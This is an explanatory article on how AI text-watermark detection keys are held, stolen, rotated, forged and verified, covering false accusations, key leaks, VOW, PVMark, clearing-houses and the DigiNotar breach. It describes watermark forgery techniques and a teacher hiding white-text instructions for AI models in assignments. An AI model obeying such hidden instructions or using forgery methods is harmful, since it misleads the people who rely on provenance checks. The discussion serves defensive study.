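Universities had disputes of this kind before text watermarks were common. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when it said yes, although ChatGPT had no way of knowing. The university later cleared several students, and one admitted to using the chatbot. That August, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

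Turnitin's detector relied on style, which is a worse basis for an accusation than a watermark. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, argues that people are far more likely to write like a model by accident than to reproduce its watermark. A watermark's false positive rate also follows from the mathematics of the key, at least when the text is not full of repeated phrases. But as in Vanderbilt's calculation, the expected number of false positives still grows with the number of papers checked.

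People trust universities with AI more than they trust the companies and governments most likely to hold detection keys. In 2023 the University of Queensland and KPMG published a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries on whom they trusted to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. About three-quarters or more had confidence in universities and research institutions. About a third had little or no confidence in governments, and the same was true of companies. The survey didn't cover watermark tests, and a student accused by their own university may trust it less.

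Someone accused on the basis of a positive watermark test needs the exact text that the accuser submitted, because a single paragraph and the whole essay can give different results. They also need the score, the threshold, and the false positive rate on similar texts. And they need to know how many texts or passages the accuser tested before this one, since a one-in-a-thousand result is unremarkable after a thousand tests.

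The signed record that the Code of Practice requires can confirm which text the accuser submitted, if someone has kept an identical copy. The record does not have to include the score or the threshold. OpenAI's yes-or-no tool would not supply them either, but Mistral's detector returns a p-value. A provider could disclose one score to the parties in a hearing without helping attackers much.

A detection result is hard to check independently. Running the same detector on the same text again will normally give the same answer and repeat any error caused by a mistake in the set-up. An independent tester would need the key or some proof that the provider had run the test correctly. The Code's list of expert users includes universities but not their students, so a university may have access to a detector that a student it accuses cannot use.

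For now, a student's best evidence is likely to be drafts, a document's edit history and the ability to explain the essay in person. The people who judge the case also need to know what the test can show. According to the United Nations University article *Provenance, Not Proof*, a professor, hiring manager or court is unlikely to have read Anthropic's help page before acting on a result. The AI Act's marking rule does not require anyone to show them the page's warnings.

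## How can a key be compromised, and can it be replaced?

A detector's false positive rate applies to texts whose authors don't have the key. Once an outsider has the key, a positive result may come from a forged watermark, and nothing in the text will distinguish it from a real one. The provider can quickly replace the key for new text by generating another random number, but it cannot do the same for text that people have already copied, printed or emailed.

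### How a key gets out

A watermark key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. An intruder needs only brief access to a machine that holds it, and an employee with the right permissions could photograph it. Stealing a large language model, by contrast, means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which network monitoring has a fair chance of detecting.

The servers that generate watermarked text need only the current key. The detector needs every key used to mark text that the provider still wants to recognise, so a thief who breaks into the detector may get years of keys at once.

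Partners, such as a cloud company that runs the model or a supplier that sells watermarking as a service, may also hold copies of the key. The provider can't inspect all of their security, and it may learn of a theft only if the partner notices and reports it.

A court or government agency may order a provider to hand over its key and forbid it to tell anyone. The provider then can't warn the people who rely on the detector, and replacing the key won't help if the order covers the new key too. The state's copy may also leak, as has happened with police wiretapping systems.

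Outsiders may also be able to approximate a key without stealing it. In 2024 Jovanović and colleagues reported that they could cheaply infer the approximate rules of some schemes from public output. Later versions of the green-list scheme are still vulnerable. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), Aremu, Hussein and colleagues tested four variants against an attacker who had collected 10,000 marked answers. With a single key, between 64% and 87% of attempts produced a harmful text that tested positive for the watermark. The researchers did not test the non-distortionary schemes that the large providers prefer.

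Cryptographers have designed "undetectable" watermarks. Without the key, no efficient program can tell marked output from unmarked, however many answers it collects, so it can't be used to find the key either. Zhao and colleagues describe a version that also survives when some words are replaced, but nobody had yet built it into a practical system for language models when they wrote.

### What a leak does to old text

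After a key leaks, both positive and negative detection results for that key become less reliable. A positive result may come from a forged watermark, and a negative result is weaker evidence that the text was never watermarked, because the key makes the watermark easier to remove.

After replacing a compromised key, the provider has to decide whether its detector should still check for the old one. If the detector drops the old key, forgeries stop testing positive, but so does all the genuine text from that period. If it keeps the key, as the Code of Practice's rule on recognising older content suggests it should, forgeries continue to test positive. A detector that can report more than yes or no could keep the key and add a warning, for example that the text matches the key used from March to May, which was stolen in June.

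Some of the evidence can still be trusted if it can be dated to before the theft. If a newspaper can show that it received a text in April, a thief who got the key in June cannot have forged its watermark. A signed detection result from April would show the same thing. But the provider has to know when the theft happened. If it knows only that the key leaked some time in the spring, everything that first appeared after the start of spring is suspect.

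Phan and colleagues recommend that providers keep a permanent record for each version of a watermark, listing the key version, the dates it was valid, the models that used it and how the provider calibrated the detector. Without this record, nobody can later work out what a positive result from a particular month meant.

A provider can also lose a key by accidentally deleting it. This would prevent anyone from forging text with the key, but also from testing text already marked with it. A careful provider therefore keeps at least one backup, which it must also protect.

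### Changing the key every month

A provider can limit the damage by changing its key regularly, which is called rotation. If it changes the key every month, a thief who copies the current key from a marking server can forge only that month's watermark. As Zhao and colleagues note, rotation is easy in most schemes because new keys take almost no effort to generate. It can be harder when the developer has trained the watermark into the model's weights, because a new key may require more training.

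The difficulty comes at detection. A text does not say which key marked it, so the detector has to try them all, and false positives add up as they do when each customer has a separate key. If each test has a false positive rate p, the rate for M keys together is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each key has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, checking a text against twelve monthly keys raises the rate to about 1.2%, and sixty keys, or five years' worth, raise it to about 5.8%. Testing a text against one more key takes microseconds in the schemes that Aremu and colleagues used, so computing time is not the obstacle to checking many keys.

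The usual remedy is the Šidák correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each key. To keep the total false-positive rate at α with M keys, the detector sets the rate for each key at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M), which is close to α/M. With twelve keys and a total rate of 1 in 1,000, the rate for each key is about 1 in 12,000.

The stricter threshold misses more marked text, especially when the text is short. Suppose a green-list watermark makes 65% of the tokens green on average, against 50% by chance, and the scores again follow bell curves of equal width. The detection rates are then roughly these:

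| Keys tested | Wrong flags per 10,000 unmarked texts, uncorrected | Corrected rate per key | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 88% | over 99% |
| 12 | 119 | 1 in 12,000 | 22% | 68% | 99% |
| 60 | 583 | 1 in 60,000 | 13% | 54% | 97% |

Rotation therefore costs little for a long essay and a lot for a product review or a social media post.

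*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) measured the same effect with a separate key for each user. The marked texts averaged 149 tokens, and the total false positive rate was fixed at 1 in 1,000. The detector traced 77% of green-list texts to the right key when there were 100 keys and 68% when there were 10,000. For Gumbel-max, the figures were 72% and 62%. The tracing rate falls gradually because the threshold rises only slowly as keys are added.

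The correction also requires accurate estimates of very rare events. Fernandez and colleagues ran the standard z-test on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys and found far more false positives than the theory predicted, because the test assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that tokens are independent. In one unmarked passage, a repeated string of formatting characters produced a p-value of 10⁻²¹. When they used exact formulas and counted each repeated sequence only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend, the measured rates closely matched the theory. A provider that corrects for sixty keys with a poorly calibrated test would still falsely accuse too many people.

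Knowing when a text was written also reduces false positives, because the detector can try fewer keys. If a teacher assigned an essay in February and a student submitted it in March, the detector needs to try only those two months' keys. The total false positive rate is then about 0.2%, even without a correction.

Another idea is to use a separate, permanent mark for detection. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, studied systems with a key for each user. With thresholds chosen for overall accuracy, the false positive rate rose from 18% with 20 keys to 30% with 2,000. They then reserved some tokens for a detection mark shared by all users and used the rest to identify the user. In the version that checked both marks, the rate stayed between 10% and 17%, with no upward trend. This works well when the many keys belong to users, but it does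 little for rotation, because a thief would most want the detection key, which never changes.

### Picking a key at random

Aremu and colleagues also use several keys, but to detect forgeries. Their provider keeps a small pool of keys and picks one at random for each query. The detector tries every key, using the Šidák correction for multiple tests. If no key matches, it reports that the text is not the provider's. If exactly one matches, it accepts the text as genuine. If two or more match, it treats the text as a probable forgery.

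This works because an attacker who learns from many answers, without knowing which key marked each one, learns a blend of all the patterns. Text written from that blend tends to match several keys. If the attacker imitates the blend more faintly to avoid matching several, the text may match none.

Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's success. Suppose a forged text matches each of r keys with the same probability p, and the matches are independent. The chance of exactly one match is

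r·p·(1 − p)^(r−1).

This probability is largest when p = 1/r, where it equals (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). With four keys, the maximum is 42%, however many answers the attacker has collected. Adding more keys barely improves the guarantee, because the maximum never falls below about 37%. The guarantee also depends on the independence assumption, which Aremu and colleagues acknowledge they have not established for forged texts.

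The measured results were better than the guarantee. In one test on a standard set of harmful requests, the share of attempts that produced a harmful text and passed the detector was as follows:

| Keys in the pool | Detector accepts any match | Detector accepts only a single match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

So most of the protection comes from rejecting texts that match more than one key. Using four keys cut the success rate of another kind of attacker, who trained a model on the collected answers, from 74–82% to 1–6%. With four keys, the detector missed only 3% of the provider's genuine text. But the watermark in these experiments was strong and the answers ran to 800 tokens, so the detector would probably miss a larger share of shorter or more weakly watermarked text.

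The defence weakens if the attacker can sort the answers by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave the attacker answers labelled with their keys, the success rate with four keys reached 65%. Attackers who had to sort the answers themselves succeeded up to 62% of the time with one scheme and 45% with another. None of the attackers had access to the detector, which would have helped them. The defence also fails against someone who changes a name in a genuine answer, because the edited text still matches one key.

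Using a pool of keys doesn't protect against theft either. A thief who steals one key can mark a text with that key alone, and the detector will accept the mark. If the provider stores the four keys on different machines, the thief needs to break into only one of them.

The single-match rule would also cause trouble in ordinary use. If someone asks a chatbot for two paragraphs in separate queries, the paragraphs will carry different keys three times out of four, and a long enough text could match both. Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector flag such text for review without accusing anyone of forgery. A provider could run both rules on the same text, using the single-match rule to check whether the model wrote a libel that somebody blames on it, and accepting any match to check whether an essay contains AI text.

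Replacing a pool of four keys every month produces 48 keys a year. Without a correction for the number of keys tested, checking each text against all 48 at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per key would wrongly flag about 4.7% of unmarked texts.

### Hardware, limits and logs

A provider can make a key much harder to copy by keeping it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes with the key and never releases it. Banks have long used such devices. Watermarking would put a heavy load on them, because it uses the key for every token of every answer, in many data centres at once. The provider can instead keep a master key in the module and have it issue each marking server a derived key valid for one day. An intruder on that server then gets only that day's key, and the module can recreate old keys for the detector, so they don't need to be stored.

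But changing keys daily gives the detector more keys to check. If each key has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, checking a year of daily keys would wrongly flag about 31% of unmarked texts. After correcting for the number of keys, the detector in the earlier example would find only about 38% of watermarked 200-token passages. Daily keys are practical mainly when someone knows roughly when the text was written.

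Secure hardware is better at preventing a key from being copied than from being misused. An insider who controls the server can still use the hardware module to mark text for as long as the access lasts. Logs can help to catch this. If the module counts the tokens it has marked and the total is higher than the number the model sent to users, someone else is probably using it. A log of who used the key and when also helps the provider work out when a key was stolen, and so which older watermarks it can still trust.

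Limiting queries to the detector slows down anyone who uses its answers to refine a forgery. Under the single-match rule, some forgeries fail because they match several keys, and Aremu and colleagues suggest that providers collect these cases as signs of a forgery campaign. If half of a forger's texts fail this way, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will. The provider can log the test result and still delete the text, as the Code requires.

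### What each extra copy adds

Suppose that each holder of a key has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published a real one. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then:

| Copies of the key | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 28 (a provider and one authority in each EU country) | 25% | 76% |

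Some holders will be less careful than others, and the least careful one adds the most risk. If one of three holders has a 10% chance of leaking the key each year and the other two have a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one leak is about 12% a year, and most of that comes from the weak holder. A provider can't lower another holder's risk by improving its own security.

Giving each holder a different key limits the damage from a leak. If a model runs on three cloud platforms that share one key, a leak from any of them compromises all of the model's text. If each platform has its own key, a leak compromises only that platform's text, and a forgery made with the stolen key shows where the leak happened. The detector then has to test three times as many keys. This works for platforms that generate text, but a body that has to test all of a provider's text needs every key.

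Rotation also creates more work for outside holders. Each new key has to reach all of them securely. A provider that changes its key every month and shares it with ten other bodies makes 120 deliveries a year, and someone could intercept any of them.

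## What goes wrong when only the provider can check?

A provider that keeps its detection key to itself, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do, has the fewest copies to guard, but nobody else can check whether its answers about which texts are watermarked are true.

### What sole custody does well

A provider that shares its key with nobody can protect it under one set of rules and replace it without sending the new one to anyone. If the key leaks, it is clear that the provider's own security failed. If three parties held the key, each could blame the other two for a leak, and text forged with the key would not show who was responsible.

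A provider that runs the detector itself can also watch for abuse. Someone trying to remove a watermark usually submits many versions of the same text, and the provider can limit their requests, return less detail or close their account the same day. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded a detector.

Sole custody of the detection key has no real drawback when a provider uses its watermark to keep its own model's output out of the next model's training data, because nobody outside the company has to believe the result. It becomes a problem when a court, a newspaper or a university has to act on the result.

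### A witness in its own case

When a company is accused of generating harmful text, the court needs to know whether the company's model wrote it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that it is unreasonable to ask the company. Only the company can run the test, and it may lose the case if it answers yes.

Sometimes a provider benefits when its detector finds a watermark. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on who gains from watermarking, note that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, so a provider could use its key to accuse a rival of copying its model. If the provider sued, the rival could not check the detector's result.

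*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) describes a more troubling hypothetical case. A senior official who favours strict rules for AI companies once wrote a dissertation without any AI help. Someone submits part of it to a provider's detector, and the provider falsely reports a watermark. The official might have to resign, and the rules might never pass. Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, admits that the story is a bit contrived, but notes that the German defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg did resign over a plagiarised dissertation. A false report would do the most damage if it came from a provider with a long record of honest answers, because people would believe it.

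Other evidence limits this power. If the official can show that the dissertation predates the model, the accusation fails. This protects nearly everyone for now, since Claude's text watermark dates only from August 2026, but it will protect fewer people every year.

A provider can also mislead without saying anything false. In the earlier example, a 200-token passage had 130 green tokens, a count that unmarked text would reach about once in 75,000 tries. The passage tests positive at a threshold of 3 in 100,000 but negative at one in a million, and a provider with heavy traffic could easily defend the stricter threshold. The provider could also leave an old key out of the search, or test the whole document when only one paragraph came from its model. In each case it could truthfully say that its detector had found no watermark. The signed results that the Code of Practice requires would expose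 a provider that gave two different answers about one text, but not one that gave the same misleading answer every time.

The key also lets a provider recognise its own model's writing when the source is supposed to be anonymous. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could test both answers for its watermark and vote for its own.

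None of these sources documents a provider lying about a text watermark. But text watermark detectors have been open to outsiders for only a few months, and a lie would be hard to document when only the provider holds the keys.

### Unmarked text for favoured customers

The provider controls the marking as well as the test, so it can leave some customers' text unwatermarked. Räz calls this "ghostwriting access" and expects that providers could charge extra for it once watermarks are standard or compulsory. The official detector would not flag the text, so the buyer would be paying partly for secrecy, as a politician does with a ghostwriter.

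Concern for its own training data may not stop a provider from giving favoured customers text that the public detector misses. Räz argues that the company could mark this text with a second key and never connect that key to the public detector. It could then filter out the text while everyone else took it for human writing. Other providers could not filter it out, so each company that did this would pollute the others' training data.

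Liu and colleagues explain that the temptation is strong because a provider that marks its text to prevent misuse bears the cost, while the benefits go mostly to schools, publishers and the public. Customers who dislike the mark can switch to a competitor or run an open model on their own computers. Some customers object even to a mark that nobody will test for. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the blogger John Gruber called it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity to hide clues about where the text came from.

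Since Liu and colleagues wrote, the AI Act has put providers that secretly exempt customers in the EU at risk of a fine. Elsewhere, such exemptions may be legal. OpenAI is open about leaving its watermark off by default in the API. A company that says it watermarks everything but makes private exceptions is a harder case.

Liu and colleagues would rather give the key to the person who wants to check the text. For example, a teacher could hide an instruction in an assignment, in white text on a white page, telling any AI model to prefer words that begin with certain letters. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the essay will contain unusually many of those words, and the teacher can count them without the provider's help. But a student who retypes the question or notices the instruction can avoid the watermark. The method also requires the model to obey hidden text in a document,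 which developers have security reasons to discourage.

### What people reveal by asking

Anyone who wants a text tested has to show it to the provider. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record. A newspaper with a leaked memo has the same problem, which is worse if the memo is about the provider. The Code of Practice tells signatories to delete submitted texts after the test, but the submitter cannot check that they did. Even if the provider deleted the memo, it would know that the newspaper had it.

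The people whose writing is tested worry instead about surveillance and concentrated power. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, report that Anthropic's watermark brought accusations of both, and that users who feel watched paraphrase their text, which destroys the signal. They propose a watermark too weak to identify any single text.

Their software generates a whole answer, and a keyed function labels it green or red. The software always keeps a green answer, but keeps a red one only with probability e^(−ε), where ε is a privacy setting, and otherwise tries again. With ε = 1 and half of all possible answers green, about 73% of marked answers come out green, against 50% of unmarked ones. A green result on one text therefore raises the odds that it is marked by a factor of less than 1.5, compared with 80 for the university detector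 described earlier, so a provider could not ruin an official with that result.

Large collections still give useful estimates of the share of marked text. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are marked, the estimate would typically fall within about two percentage points of the true 10%. With only 100 essays and a looser setting of ε = 2, the typical error in Han and Hashimoto's experiments was about 11 points. A watermark like this would suit a researcher measuring how much AI text a journal publishes. It would be useless to a court, and it is doubtful whether text marked this way would count as "detectable" under the AI Act.

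### Checking the provider without seeing its key

Courts and newspapers need results about single texts, and cryptography can remove some of the trust those results require. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, designed a system in which the provider keeps its key, never sees the text and cannot pass off a wrong result as a right one. It uses a green-list watermark in which the colour of each token depends on the key, the token itself and the two tokens before it. A check works like this:

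1. Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed setup record. It contains a public key computed from the secret one, which commits the provider to that secret key without revealing it. The record also fixes the share of green tokens, the statistical test and the threshold, and lists the products whose output the provider promises to mark.
2. The checker, who has the text, makes a list of every distinct group of three consecutive tokens and converts each group into a number, x.
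3. For each group, the checker picks a random secret number r and sends the provider x^r. This is the disguise.
4. The provider raises each disguised number to the power s, its secret key, and sends back the answers with one short proof that it used the committed key for all of them.
5. The checker verifies the proof against the public key and stops if it fails.
6. The checker removes the disguise, which leaves x^s. A standard function turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if that number is below one half.
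7. The checker counts the green tokens and calculates the p-value on their own computer.

The checker can remove the disguise because the order of the powers makes no difference. The arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose it wraps around at 23, the token group becomes x = 2, and the checker picks r = 3. The checker sends 2³ = 8. The provider's key is s = 5, and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, so the provider returns 16. In this small system, raising a number to the power 4 undoes raising it to the power 3. The checker calculates 16⁴, which leaves 9, the same remainder as 2⁵. The provider saw only 8, and with r = 7 it would have seen 13 for the same three words. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out s from the answers.

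The provider learns how many groups the checker sent, which reveals roughly how long the text is. It can also see which account sent them and when.

The checker keeps a record of the exchange. Anyone with the text, this record and the setup record can repeat the calculation without contacting the provider, and either confirm the result or find that the record is false. Unlike a signed result under the Code, this record proves that the answer was correct for the committed key, so a judge would not have to take the provider's word for it.

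The lie about the dissertation would fail under VOW. Once the provider commits to a key, the colours of every existing text are fixed, so the provider cannot make an unwatermarked one test positive.

### What VOW costs

Luan and colleagues tested VOW with a small open model. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, it detected 93.6% of watermarked 100-token texts and 99.4% of 200-token ones. It wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the ten allowed in theory.

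| Measure | Without a watermark | With VOW |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how surprising another model finds the text) | 5.10 | 6.71 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| Programming problems solved | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Time per token, one request at a time | 25 ms | 31 ms |
| Time per token, 32 requests at once | 33 ms | 80 ms |

Checking a 500-token text takes about 62 milliseconds of computation, and the exchange uses some 13.5 times as much data as the text itself, or about 27 kilobytes for a page of 2,000 characters. Providers will care more about the loss of quality than about this overhead. A weaker setting recovered most of the lost programming score and still found 98.7% of marked texts. VOW works only with green lists of this kind. The watermark in Claude and Gemini also takes its scores from a keyed function of each token and its context, so a similar protocol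 looks possible, but Luan and colleagues have not built one.

Like other watermarks, VOW fails when text is rewritten. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even at a much looser threshold.

Its privacy also helps forgers. The checker learns the colour of every token, so a forger can write a text with an ordinary model and ask about the model's most likely candidate for each token. The forger keeps it if it is green, and otherwise asks about the second most likely candidate and uses that if it is green. About three-quarters of the tokens end up green. Luan and colleagues built 1,000 texts of about 300 tokens this way, and all of them tested positive for the watermark. Each text took about 450 questions and no knowledge of the key, and the texts read almost as smoothly as ordinary watermarked ones.

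The same trick works on other green-list detectors that reveal individual colours, but their operators can read the submitted texts and notice one growing word by word. The operator of a VOW service sees only disguised numbers. It could limit each account to, for example, ten requests a day, since an honest checker needs only one per text. A forger who sent one question per request would then need about 45 days for each text. But the forger could instead use a single request to ask about every likely continuation for the next eight words. That takes 510 questions, no more than an honest check of a long essay, and reduces the work to 38 requests, or four days. Luan and colleagues mention batching but don't calculate how much it would help a forger. Under the Code, providers cannot limit the expert groups' requests.

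A provider that can't see the text therefore loses much of its ability to spot abuse, which was one of the main reasons for leaving detection to the provider. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that check their own documents, such as a company that wants to know whether its internal reports followed its rules on AI. Forgery matters less in such checks than in a libel case.

### Proving the test instead of hiding the text

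A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to watermark detection. The provider runs the test itself and publishes a proof that it counted the green tokens correctly with its secret key. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the key.

The method turns the whole test into a long list of equations that cover looking up each token, calculating the keyed random number, comparing it with the threshold and adding up the results. Ordinary random number generators are slow to prove in this form, so Duan and colleagues replace them with cryptographic hash functions. They also combine the checks on many stretches of text into one, which keeps the proof practical to compute.

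PVMark covers more kinds of watermark than VOW, including SynthID-Text, the family to which Claude's mark belongs. But the provider has to mark its text with the new functions, so the proofs would not work for text already marked with a different function. Both the provider and whoever verifies the proof can also see the text, which is acceptable for a published libel but not for a medical record. Because the provider can read the texts, it can choose which ones it will prove anything about.

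Duan and colleagues imagine a lawsuit in which a provider accuses someone of using its model without permission. If the court asked for evidence, the provider would have to hand over its detection key, which could then leak. PVMark lets the provider prove its detection result without revealing the key.

A proof of this kind means little unless the provider committed to its key beforehand. If a company could choose the key after seeing the text, it could pick almost any other key and correctly prove that a marked text tests negative. To make an unmarked text test positive at a threshold of one in 100,000, it would need to try about 100,000 keys, which a computer can do quickly. VOW's setup record, published before anyone uses the watermark, prevents both kinds of cheating.

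*PP-Mark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for images, produces its proof when the model generates the image instead of when someone tests it. An image passes only if it carries the watermark and comes with a valid proof from the generator, so adding the watermark alone is not enough to forge one. A proof attached to text would be lost when the text is copied, just as metadata is.

### What no proof can settle

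A provider that uses VOW can still refuse to check a text. Because it cannot read the text, it cannot reject only the damaging documents, but it can refuse requests from a particular newspaper or go offline during a lawsuit. Liu and colleagues note that restricting detection to chosen groups also raises concerns about fairness and competition, for instance if a company denies access to a rival. A refusal is at least visible, and a court could order the company to answer.

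The provider can still produce marked text whenever it likes. It can't add a watermark to a dissertation that already exists, but an employee could use the key to write a new text and put someone else's name on it. The proof that the text fits the key would be valid.

Exemptions from watermarking for favoured customers are the hardest problem to uncover. If the provider never marked a text, every test will correctly find no watermark, and a perfect proof of that result will confirm it. Räz quotes researchers who described having to trust providers to insert the mark as the "main inherent limitation of watermarking".

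VOW's setup record helps a little because it lists the products the provider has promised to mark, and outsiders can buy access to those products and test the output. If a provider secretly left 1% of ordinary accounts unmarked, someone who opened 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unmarked account. But if the exceptions exist only in private contracts, opening accounts will never reveal them, and someone would have to look inside the company.

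## Could an independent third party hold the keys?

If a third party held the detection key, a court that doubted a provider's word could ask that party to run the test. Räz proposes a "watermarking clearing-house", a body independent of the AI companies that would keep the keys secret and test texts on request. It could perhaps also name the provider whose watermark it found.

### Deposit the keys or issue them

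Räz describes two ways to set up the clearing-house. Providers could create their own keys and deposit copies, or the clearing-house could create the keys and issue them to the providers.

Whether the provider deposits its key with a clearing-house or the clearing-house picks the key, someone other than the provider reports the result. But a provider that deposits its own key can rig the test in advance by trying random keys until one fits a particular text, such as the official's dissertation in Räz's example. The clearing-house would then run the test honestly and report a watermark. A provider that changes its key every month could do this to a different text each month. The provider can't rig the test this way if the clearing-house picks the key at random.

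Even if a third party issues the keys, a provider can still mark a new text and put someone else's name on it. Under either version, the provider can also leave a favoured customer's text unmarked. A clearing-house would be no more able than any other outsider to discover exceptions that exist only in private contracts.

*CredID* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed version of the issuing scheme. When a user sends a prompt, the provider asks the third party for a seed, a number that steers the watermark. The request includes the model's name, its version and the time, but not the prompt. The third party computes the seed from a secret identifier it has assigned to that provider. To test a text, the third party sends the providers the text and a table of candidate seeds. They report how well each seed fits, and the third party decides by a vote.

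This protects users' prompts and lets each provider keep its own marking method. But the accused provider takes part in the test, and every participating provider sees the text. The table also gives providers the seeds behind their rivals' text, which is much of what a forger would need.

### One place to ask

A clearing-house could save readers from having to ask each provider separately. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), which deals with watermarks in computer code, describes a service that tests each submission against the keys of all registered providers. At about 40 milliseconds per key, checking a handful of major providers takes less than a second.

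Searching that many keys makes false positives harder to control. If twenty providers each use twelve monthly keys, the clearing-house has 240 keys to try. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per key, about 21% of unmarked texts would match at least one. Keeping the overall rate at 1 in 1,000 would require a rate of about 1 in 240,000 per key. In the earlier example, where 65% of marked tokens are green, the detector would then find about 42% of marked 200-token texts, compared with 88% with only one key.

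Checking a text against many keys raises the chance of a false positive, whether a clearing-house does it or a teacher sends an essay to twenty separate detectors. In the teacher's case, probably nobody corrects for this. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate, about 18% of unmarked essays would test positive on at least one. A clearing-house knows how many keys it has tried, so it can correct for this and publish a single threshold for everyone.

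A clearing-house would also let a newspaper test a leaked memo about a provider without showing it to that provider. If a provider closed down, the clearing-house would already have a copy of its key. Under the Code of Practice, a failing company has to arrange the handover of its detector itself.

### Every key in one place

If each of the twenty providers has a 1% chance of leaking its key in a given year, and the clearing-house has the same chance, each provider's risk roughly doubles, to about 2%. A leak at the clearing-house would also expose all twenty providers, so the clearing-house would be a much more attractive target than any one of them. A dishonest employee there could forge any provider's watermark or secretly test other people's writing.

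Liu and colleagues point out that restricting detection to selected groups requires costly central infrastructure, so a clearing-house would need funding. Its main users would probably be the expert groups, but it could hardly charge them, because the Code entitles them to free and unlimited detection from the providers. The providers could pay instead, but the clearing-house would then depend on the companies whose texts it tests.

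A clearing-house that wanted to please those companies could do so without lying, by setting a very strict threshold and calling it caution, so that fewer texts that might embarrass them would test positive. If several clearing-houses competed for business, providers could move to the most accommodating one. A single clearing-house would be harder to pressure in this way, but the public would have no alternative if it became too close to the industry.

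### What happened to DigiNotar

Web security has depended on trusted third parties for decades. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2011, any trusted authority could sign a certificate for any website, so a break-in at a small one could endanger users anywhere.

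DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a private venture by notaries, suffered such a break-in. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated it, gave the details in *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011 and reached the part with the certificate servers on 1 July. From 10 July the intruder issued false certificates, of which Fox-IT identified 531. One covered Google's sites, and an attacker used it for weeks to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The attacker probably intercepted their traffic and may have obtained their passwords.

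DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not announce the breach. According to *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a post by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the company acknowledged the breach only after someone in Iran wrote on a forum about a warning they received when trying to log in to Gmail.

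Browser makers then stopped trusting any DigiNotar certificates, including genuine ones. Dutch government websites relied on those certificates, so the state took over the company's operations and arranged with Microsoft to delay its block in the Netherlands while officials found replacements. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, criticises both steps for lacking a legal basis. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt that September.

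A clearing-house could fail in the same way. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder didn't have to extract them. Staff had activated keys with smartcards, and the intruder used the active ones through the servers connected to the module. The intruder also tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on the compromised servers. Fox-IT therefore could not rule out further false certificates, and every certificate from the affected servers became suspect.

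A clearing-house would need to keep its logs on separate machines and have a legal duty to report break-ins quickly. It would also need insurance or reserves, since a bankrupt body can't compensate a student who lost a degree because of its error. The law should specify in advance who takes over if it fails.

A clearing-house would be more dangerous than a certificate authority in one respect. It would hold the providers' actual marking keys, whereas a certificate authority never needs a website's private key. DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from another company, but nobody could replace the watermarks in text that people had already copied.

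### What a public log can catch

After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers and certificate authorities adopted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to the logs, but nobody can quietly remove them. According to *RFC 9162*, an IETF technical standard for the system, the logs allow people to find out about false certificates that name them, but don't prevent those certificates from being issued.

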